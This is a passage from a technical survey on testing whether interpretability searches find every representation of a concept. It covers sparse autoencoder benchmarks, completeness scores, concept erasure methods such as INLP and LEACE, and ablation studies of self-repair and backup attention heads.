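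These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. About 30% of latents scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

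The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is generous to the baselines, because it compares the trained SAEs with whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matched them on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each average came from only three training runs.

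The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, since its latents could have partly learned real features. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have one of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the start to 0.95, which caps the similarity to such a feature at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64.

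So an SAE can do fairly well on these tests even if its directions match the network's features poorly. The tests are also limited as checks of completeness, because they cover only latents that the SAE has or concepts that the researcher chose in advance. None of them involves a search for features that the SAE missed.

### A larger benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial test meant to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features form 128 family trees. A child feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and two children of the same parent can't be active together. Some features also tend to occur together. Features overlap less than in the 100-dimensional test, producing noise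 of about 0.2 times a feature's typical strength instead of 0.45.

They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents because, they say, an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. They score an SAE by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also treat each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and compute its F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most of the feature's occurrences and on little else.

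Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. Supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so good linear detectors exist, but the SAEs, trained without labels, did not learn them. Allowing more active latents let the SAEs detect more of each feature's occurrences but also produced more false positives.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. An SAE of this type chooses the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. When features overlap, the remainder can resemble a feature that isn't present, and using that feature's latent still reduces the reconstruction error. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fit the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while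 their recovery of the features got worse.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK recovered features best, with an average similarity of 0.64 when 20 latents were active, and Matryoshka was last, with 0.31. The SAEs that explained more variance also recovered features better, but even the Matryoshka SAE explained 77% of the variance, which would look respectable on its own. The best type of SAE for recovering features remains unsettled, because the two groups measured recovery differently and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK.

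A perfect score on this benchmark does not mean the search was complete. An SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 true features would score 1 on both measures but have no latent for the other three-quarters. Both scores are averages over the SAE's latents, so they measure how good those latents are and not how many features are missing.

### An audit of the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial data to check SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. SAEBench includes versions of the probing, interpretability and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin asked whether each test gives the same SAE the same score when repeated, whether scores improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with how well the SAE actually recovers features, where this can be measured.

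Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. In the first, the researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In the second, the researcher switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether the damage stays confined to that probe. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

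Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the artificial data, with latents that exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. On the bias-removal test, at the standard setting of ten latents, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This may be partly because the test switches off ten latents, but a perfect SAE has only one for the unwanted feature, so the other nine represent something else. If an SAE spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents, the test can switch off those ten without touching unrelated ones. If this explanation is right, the test can give higher scores to SAEs with the kind of spreading that makes a concept hard to find.

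The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On artificial data, probing scores generally rose as SAEs recovered the true features better, but they stopped rising too early. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, while the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several imperfect latents into a good detector, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the dictionary has one clean latent for the feature or 16 partial ones.

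Small differences between SAEs were even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On some tests, including the two that had done badly, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant once could therefore choose among them largely by chance.

### What artificial data leave open

These experiments show that an SAE can score well while missing most features, but not how many features a given SAE has missed in a language model. Recovery in the artificial tests depends on the number of features, how often each is active, and how much they overlap or occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't base any of these settings on knowledge of a real model, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include in the tests.

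Tests on artificial data could overstate or understate how well an SAE works. Both groups represent every feature as a single straight direction, which suits SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues also expect that adding correlations between features would make recovery harder. But their test has 32 features per dimension, and real layers may have fewer, which could make recovery easier.

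It is also unclear whether TopK's advantage carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because frozen TopK SAEs did about as well as trained ones on Gemma. But they acknowledge that those tests can't be used to determine whether an SAE has recovered the true features, so the similar results are weak evidence about TopK either way.

These tests give each feature only one direction, which is their main gap for someone looking for every representation of a concept. Chanin's audit comes closest to testing a fragmented concept. In some of its tasks, a probe must detect whether feature A *or* feature B is active, sometimes when the SAE has room for only one of them. These tasks measure how well the probe detects the combined concept, but they don't check whether the search found both directions.

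### A completeness score that ignores copies

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues measures the sufficiency of the concepts found. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, let $h(x)$ be the activation and $F$ the rest of the network, which turns an activation into a predicted class. The concept scores $v(x)$ are the activation's components along the concept directions, with small values set to zero and the result rescaled. A function $g$ tries to rebuild a usable activation from these scores alone. The completeness score is

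$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr[F(g(v(x))) = y] - a_r}{\Pr[F(h(x)) = y] - a_r},$$

where $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\sup_g$ means the best result that any $g$ can achieve. In practice, they train a small neural network as $g$. If a network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes and its concept scores are enough for 82%, then $\eta = (0.82 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.9$.

The score can be very sensitive to a missing concept. Yeh and colleagues give the example of $m$ independent concepts, each present half the time, and an output that depends on whether an odd number of them are present. The score is 1 with all $m$ concepts but falls to 0 if any one is left out, because the rest give no information about the output.

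This works because every concept in the example carries information that the others lack. A redundant copy doesn't. Suppose a network represents stripes with the same strength $s$ along two perpendicular directions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a search finds only $c_1$. The function $g$ can read $s$ from $c_1$ and write it back along both directions:

$$g(s) = s\,c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

The rest of the network then receives everything it would normally receive about stripes. If the search found the other concepts that matter, $\eta$ is 1, even though the search missed half of the directions for stripes. The score would be the same if there were ten copies and the search found only one. It would also be the same if the network used only $c_2$ for its predictions, because $g$ can rebuild $c_2$ from the copy that the search found.

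A missing fragment lowers the score, but the drop can be tiny. In the earlier example, a detector that missed the bridge in engineering texts still labelled 99.8% of passages correctly. If detecting the bridge is the network's whole task and random guessing is right half the time, $\eta$ is 0.996.

The choice of $g$ can also distort the result. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested the score on an explanation that should have been perfect and on one with random concepts. With one way of training $g$, accuracy was 9% for the perfect concepts and 97.6% for the random ones. With another, it was about 6% for both. Their $g$ had about a million parameters. A large enough set of random directions can preserve most of the information in an activation, and a $g$ of that size may be able to decode it even if the directions mean nothing to a person.

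Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, link this kind of completeness to reconstruction. If changing an activation never changes the output by more than $L$ times as much, then

$$\text{completeness error} \leq \text{fidelity error} \leq L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The fidelity error is the typical change in the output when the network receives the reconstructed activation instead of the original. The completeness error is the smallest error any function could achieve in predicting the output from the concepts. Running the network on the reconstruction is one way to make that prediction, so a perfect reconstruction guarantees that the concepts are enough to reproduce the output. But for an SAE that explains 71% of the variance, the typical residual is $\sqrt{0.29}$, or 54%, of the activation's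 typical distance from its average, so a bound based on the reconstruction error may be too loose to be useful. An accurate output also doesn't guarantee an accurate reconstruction, since a network may ignore most of an activation.

In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst object to Yeh and colleagues' score for this reason. They propose measuring the share of the activations' variance that lies in the space spanned by the concept directions. They applied a version of this measure, restricted to the components with the most variance, to concepts that other researchers had used to explain three AI systems for computer networks. They rated the concepts for congestion control "substantially" complete, and those for video streaming and for detecting denial-of-service attacks "moderately" complete.

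Unlike $\eta$, this measure falls when the search misses a copy of stripes, because the variance along $c_2$ lies outside the space that the search found. But like explained variance, it barely changes when the missing concept is rare. For example, a missing copy of the bridge would lower it by less than one part in a million. It can also be high even if the search found no concepts, since any $n$ independent directions in an $n$-dimensional layer span the whole space and score 100%.

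## Erasing a concept and searching again

A more direct way to check a search is to delete what it found and search again. If a new probe can still detect the Golden Gate Bridge, the deletion left something behind. Repeating this until no probe succeeds may not find every direction, because a probe can fail while much of the concept remains. A probe can also succeed because of something other than a representation of the bridge.

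### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this cycle into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe, with weights $w$, to predict the concept.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every activation, so that the probe gives them all the same score:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

3. Train a new probe on the new activations and test it on held-out examples.
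4. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the more common label. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new probe.

Each new probe is perpendicular to all earlier ones, so in $n$ dimensions the process ends after at most $n$ rounds. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues chose the number of rounds themselves.

They first removed gender from a set of word embeddings called GloVe. They labelled 7,500 words as male, 7,500 as female and 7,500 as neutral. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male words from the female ones perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of erasing and searching again, and to 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. To remove gender from short biographies, they used 300 probes on the 768-dimensional vectors from the language model BERT.

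Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their component along a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. Because that one direction determined every label, the later probes must have used other properties correlated with it. Whether those properties are also representations of gender depends on the definition, as it did for San Francisco and the bridge.

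Noise can also make the number of rounds too high. In the earlier example with two unequally noisy entries, INLP needs two rounds, although the class averages differ along only one direction. If we add a third entry that also averages $\pm 1$ and has a noise variance of 4, successive probes are right 98.9%, 81% and 64% of the time, so INLP needs three rounds, though the class averages still differ along one direction, $(1,1,1)$. With equal noise, the number would be too low instead, because a single round would remove every copy.

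*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the gender experiment with a single projection along the difference between the class averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the space less. The paper also found that most of INLP's effects came after it had already hidden gender from these classifiers, so many of the later rounds were probably removing something else.

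### Why a probe's training accuracy proves nothing

INLP needs held-out examples because a linear probe can fit almost any labels if the space is large enough. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 exactly how often this happens. Take $N$ points in $n$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and label each one by tossing a coin. The probability that some linear boundary through the origin separates the two labels is

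$$2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

which is also the probability of getting fewer than $n$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. In 4,096 dimensions, it is exactly one half for 8,192 points. The change around this number is abrupt: the probability is about 98% for 8,000 points and 1% for 8,400.

A researcher who trains a probe on 5,000 passages in a layer of this size could therefore reach 100% training accuracy for a concept that does not exist. If she judged each round of INLP by training accuracy, she could keep finding "directions" that only reflect accidents of her sample. Real activations are not scattered as evenly as Cover's theorem assumes, so the exact threshold will differ, but she would still have to test each probe on new passages to learn whether it has found anything real.

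### Equal averages and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a layer linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. Erasing a binary concept in this sense therefore requires passages with the concept and passages without it to have the same average activation.

If both classes have the same average activation, no linear probe with a convex loss, such as the usual one for classification, can do better than a constant guess. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score never raises the average loss. Since the probe is linear, that average score is its score for the class's average activation, which is the same for both classes. The replacement therefore gives every passage the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original probe.

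Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose a share $\pi$ of passages have the concept, with average activation $\mu_1$, and the rest average $\mu_0$. The best constant guess is a probability of $\pi$ for every passage. Starting from that guess, with $w = 0$, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the averages differ at all, a small step in the direction of the difference lowers the loss, so the probe beats the constant guess.

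One direction is always enough to guard a binary concept, because the difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is a single vector however many copies of the concept there are. Suppose ten entries each rise by 4 when the bridge appears, and each has its own noise. The difference between the averages points equally along all ten. Removing that direction subtracts the mean of the ten entries from each of them. This cancels the shared rise of 4 and leaves only noise, so the researcher erases all ten copies without learning how many there were.

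Many projections can make the averages equal. The one that Belrose and colleagues call LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations are correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a binary concept, if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, this simplifies to

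$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures the concept along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the filter that detects it best. The formula subtracts that amount along $\delta$, the pattern in which the network writes the concept. INLP uses the filter for both steps, so it can fail to remove part of the concept.

Erasing a concept with $k$ values requires removing at most $k - 1$ directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

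To deal with copies in other layers, the concept can be erased from one layer at a time, in order. LEACE is fitted to the first layer, the edited activations are run through to the next layer, and LEACE is fitted again there. Fitting it to every layer of the unedited model would not be enough, because editing one layer changes the activations in all later layers. A non-linear layer can also make information readable to a linear probe when no linear probe could read it in the layer before.

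The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a probe trained and tested on those data will score at chance by construction, so low training accuracy after LEACE is as uninformative as high training accuracy before it. On new data, some difference between the averages remains. If the original signal was strong, the squared size of this difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 normally distributed examples, half of them with the concept, a probe that used the leftover direction would be right about 58% of the time. A researcher who searched again with plenty of new data could mistake this estimation error for a missed copy of the concept.

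### A concept that survives in two contexts

A concept can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose a layer has three coordinates. The third is $+1$ in travel writing and $-1$ in engineering texts, which are equally common. The concept $z$ is $+1$ if a passage mentions the bridge and $-1$ if it doesn't, and both values are equally common in each context. The network adds $z$ to the first coordinate in travel writing and to the second in engineering texts. Both of these coordinates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

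Before any erasure, a linear probe can add the first two coordinates. The sum is $z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the probe is right with probability $\Phi(1/0.71)$, or 92%. A reader that uses the third coordinate to choose between the other two is right 97.7% of the time because it picks up less noise.

Averaged over both contexts, the first two coordinates are each 0.5 when the bridge is present and $-0.5$ when it is absent. The difference between the class averages is therefore $(1,1,0)$. Removing that direction leaves the third coordinate and the difference between the first two:

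$$h_1 - h_2 = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}z + \text{noise} & \text{in travel writing,} \\ -z + \text{noise} & \text{in engineering texts.}\end{cases}$$

This difference averages zero whether or not the passage mentions the bridge. A linear probe trained on what is left gives every passage the same score, so it is right half the time and INLP would stop after one round. But multiplying the difference by the third coordinate corrects the sign in engineering texts and gives $z$ plus noise with the same standard deviation of 0.71. A reader that does this is right 92% of the time, so the erasure has lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points for a reader that uses the context.

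A linear rule can still do better than chance here if someone designs it for accuracy instead of training it with the usual loss. For example, a single linear threshold can answer "bridge" only when the passage is travel writing and $h_1 - h_2$ is positive. This rule is right 92% of the time in travel writing and half the time in engineering texts, or 71% overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness concerns average loss, and no linear score can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

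He and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations vary with the concept along different lines in two contexts, LEACE leaves a linear signal in at least one of them, because it removes only one direction for a binary concept. The truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found are an example. Deleting the general direction $t_G$ leaves $t_P$, which still separates true from false statements if you know whether each statement is negated.

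If the researcher knows the contexts, she can erase the concept within each one. A version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues removes both directions at once. She needs labels for the context and the concept to fit it, but not to apply it to new activations. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their dataset of biographies, where gender could be hidden in the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, so they trained each probe on one randomly chosen profession. With 28 professions, this is another reason not to interpret their 300 probes as 300 directions of gender.

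He and colleagues found that the problem occurs in real networks. They applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the context and the other as the concept. In all four models, the concept remained detectable within contexts. They also tried to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, in models whose output doctors might share to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the edited vectors was worse at detecting it than one who knew only the diagnosis.

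None of this helps if the network divides its cases along a line that nobody has thought to label.

### Erasing the wrong thing

A second search can also fail because the first erasure removed information about something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept has its own coordinates and these are enough to classify every example correctly. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, will still use other coordinates if they happen to predict the concept on the hardest examples.

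Suppose the first coordinate measures the bridge and the second measures San Francisco, and the four kinds of passage below are equally common.

| Passage | Activation | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, San Francisco | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Bridge, another city | $(3, -1)$ | $(2, -2)$ |
| No bridge, another city | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| No bridge, San Francisco | $(-3, 1)$ | $(-2, 2)$ |

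The first coordinate alone separates the bridge passages from the others, with a margin of 1. A probe along $(1,1)$ also classifies all four passages correctly, with a larger margin of 1.41, so training tends to find that probe instead. Deleting its direction removes both the bridge and the city from half the passages and leaves both readable in the other half. LEACE would also measure the bridge along $(1,1)$ here, but it would subtract along $(1,0)$, the difference between the class averages. That removes the bridge from all four passages and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

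To test INLP on real text, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that ignored the concept, so a correct removal should not have affected them. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing unless the task label and the concept were uncorrelated in INLP's training data. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. On a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier had become sensitive to the concept by the round in which its accuracy began to drop. Adding or removing the concept changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

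LEACE avoids the mistake in the table, but it can still remove too much when the concept and another property are correlated overall. Suppose a layer has a direction for San Francisco and none for the bridge. Half the passages are about San Francisco, and the bridge appears in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 80% of bridge passages are about San Francisco, compared with 40% of the others, so the average activations of the two groups differ along the San Francisco direction. LEACE deletes that direction, even though the layer doesn't represent the bridge.

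He and colleagues show that every linear eraser faces this conflict. If an erasure keeps a linear signal for San Francisco, that signal still predicts the bridge. The overall averages can then be equal only if a bridge signal within the San Francisco passages, or within the others, cancels it out. So a linear eraser must remove the city signal, leave the bridge readable within at least one context, or leave a linear probe able to predict the bridge from the city. The last option may be best for someone who wants to delete only the bridge, but a later probe will then succeed even if the search was complete.

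### Readers that are not linear

After the 35 rounds on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the resulting vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance. Someone who tried only the support vector machine might have concluded that the vectors no longer contained gender information.

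Several groups have also tried to erase concepts so that non-linear probes can't recover them. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP by replacing its linear probes with neural networks and using their gradients to decide how to move each activation. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, make the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, not only the averages, but they describe the general problem as largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually remove the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept, which lets them track how much useful information is lost. They report that erasure loses less of this information in more capable models, which represent different properties more separately.

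Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can protect a concept from every non-linear reader without serious damage, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Earlier researchers found that erasure designed for one kind of kernel often fails against another. In the worst case, a network could encode a concept cryptographically, making it computationally infeasible to find. The third coordinate in the two-context example is like a one-bit key, which a small neural network could easily learn to use. A longer key could defeat every probe a researcher has time to train. A failed search therefore can't prove that a concept is absent, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such codes, so this possibility alone is no reason to expect hidden concepts.

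Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information could survive if the erasure were perfect. They require that the erased activation $Y$ have zero mutual information with the concept $A$, so that no reader of any kind can learn anything about $A$ from $Y$. They prove that $Y$ can then retain at most

$$I(Y;X) \leq H(X \mid A),$$

where $X$ is the original activation and $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know the concept. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that no activation occurs both with and without the concept. The activation then determines the concept, and perfect erasure has to cost at least the information in the concept itself, which is one bit if half the passages mention the bridge.

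Suppose there are four equally common activations, two with the bridge and two without. We can erase the bridge by pairing each activation that has it with one that doesn't, and giving both members of a pair the same new value, with a different value for each pair. This retains one of the original two bits, which reaches the bound.

They argue that the bound is out of reach when the two groups have differently shaped distributions, but that is too pessimistic if the erasure can use randomness. Suppose the two bridge activations still occur equally often within their group, while the other two occur 90% and 10% of the time within theirs. Let $Y$ have three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups:

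| Original activation | Share of its group | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, first | 50% | always 1 |
| Bridge, second | 50% | 2 with probability 0.8, otherwise 3 |
| No bridge, first | 90% | 1 with probability 5/9, otherwise 2 |
| No bridge, second | 10% | always 3 |

The new value contains no information about whether the bridge is present, but anyone who knows whether it is present can work out the original activation from the new value. The new value therefore retains 0.73 bits, which equals $H(X \mid A)$.

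So the loss of information need not be large. It is harder to know the distribution of activations within each group, which Chowdhury and colleagues have to estimate from samples for real embeddings. Even if the information is preserved, the rest of the network may not be able to use it. The pairing in the first example was arbitrary, and a later layer trained on the original activations could not use the new values.

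In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together instead of estimating the distribution. An encoder compresses each activation into an erased version, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the erased version and the concept's label. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the erased version and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the erased version contains everything in the activation except the concept.

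Their proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the activation represents, which would be false for the bridge and San Francisco. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the ideal result. After erasure on BERT vectors of biographies, a classifier could predict gender about 56% of the time, which they treat as roughly chance, and another could predict profession 74% of the time. At about the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was only 56% to 61%. On vectors from a LLaMA model, profession accuracy was higher, at about 81%, but gender was still predictable about 63% of the time.

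Even a perfect erasure removes a concept only from the activations it covers. He et al. give an example with two independent, random bits, the concept and a context. The erased activation records only whether the two bits are equal. The activation alone reveals nothing about the concept, so every probe on it will fail. But anyone who also knows the context can work out the concept, and in a transformer the context might be available at another token or in another layer.

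## Testing a search by ablation

Probes test whether activations still contain information about a concept, while ablation can test whether the network still uses the concept. For example, a researcher removes every representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that her search found, then runs the network. She concludes that she found them all if the model can no longer talk about the bridge, and that she missed some if it still can.

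Ablation doesn't reliably show whether a search found every copy of a concept. If the behaviour survives, the researcher may have missed a copy, or later layers may have made up for the loss. If it disappears, copies may still remain, because the ablation may have damaged something else or the network may not use those copies on the inputs she tested.

### When either copy is enough

Suppose two components of a network, A and B, each output 1 when a passage mentions the bridge and 0 when it doesn't. The network outputs "bridge" if the two values add up to more than 0.5.

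| Components removed | Sum on a bridge passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | bridge |
| A | 1 | bridge |
| B | 1 | bridge |
| A and B | 0 | no bridge |

When two components hold copies of the same information, a researcher who removes one at a time sees no effect and may conclude that neither matters. To be sure of finding such copies among 20 candidates, she would have to test every combination. Each candidate can be present or absent, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one second each. With 40 candidates, it would take about 35,000 years.

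In simple cases, she can remove all 20 candidates and restore them one at a time. Restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back, so 20 tests are enough to find both. But if the network needs either A and B together or C and D together, removing any one of the four has no effect, and neither does restoring just one after removing all 20. She would have to test all 190 pairs, and she could still miss a larger group of components.

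Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a real case in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three main attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) help write the name, and earlier research had found eight backup heads. On such prompts, the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

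Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the intact model. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it may all be identical. So they remove the main heads first and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other head $u$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the main heads} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}.$$

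This method needs only two tests per candidate. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

The method has to start from the right components. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, lowered the 94% to 40%, which is worse than chance. The method can also fail if there are more than two copies. If A, B and C are each enough and the researcher removes only A, then removing either B or C still has no effect because the other remains, so neither shows any growth. In GPT-2 small, the backups respond gradually as more of the main heads are removed, which makes them easier to find. In tests on several kinds of circuit, growth agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

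### Later layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then compared the actual drop in the score of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer normally adds to that score.

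When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. If the removed layer normally added 1 to the score of the top answer, the score fell by only about 0.3. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that added more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which process each token separately. These normally lower the top answer's score, but lowered it less after the ablation. Dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause, can't explain the compensation here because this model was trained without it.

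Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and tested the models on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the score is the one the model gives to the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score even rose after they removed a helpful head.

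Self-repair can happen without a second copy. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score and a later one reacts to it by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the network has repaired 70% of the loss, but no other component has taken over the early component's function. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way, and a few of them often accounted for much of the repair.

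Some self-repair comes from normalisation, which divides the final activation by a scale factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and amplifies everything that is left. If nothing else changes, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

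If the score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why real backups might exist. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, each responding to a signal that the task still needs doing. Normally the earliest of these heads performs it. If that head is removed, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the activations that the main heads normally read, the backups began to do the main heads' job. They call the hypothesis speculative, and the model does not seem to compensate at all for the loss of some kinds of head. But if the hypothesis is right, a backup head need not contain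 a second representation of the concept, because both heads could be reading the same one.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the compensation is already at work in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed the neurons' signal by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and $-1$ is the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later direction $r$ to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

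$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

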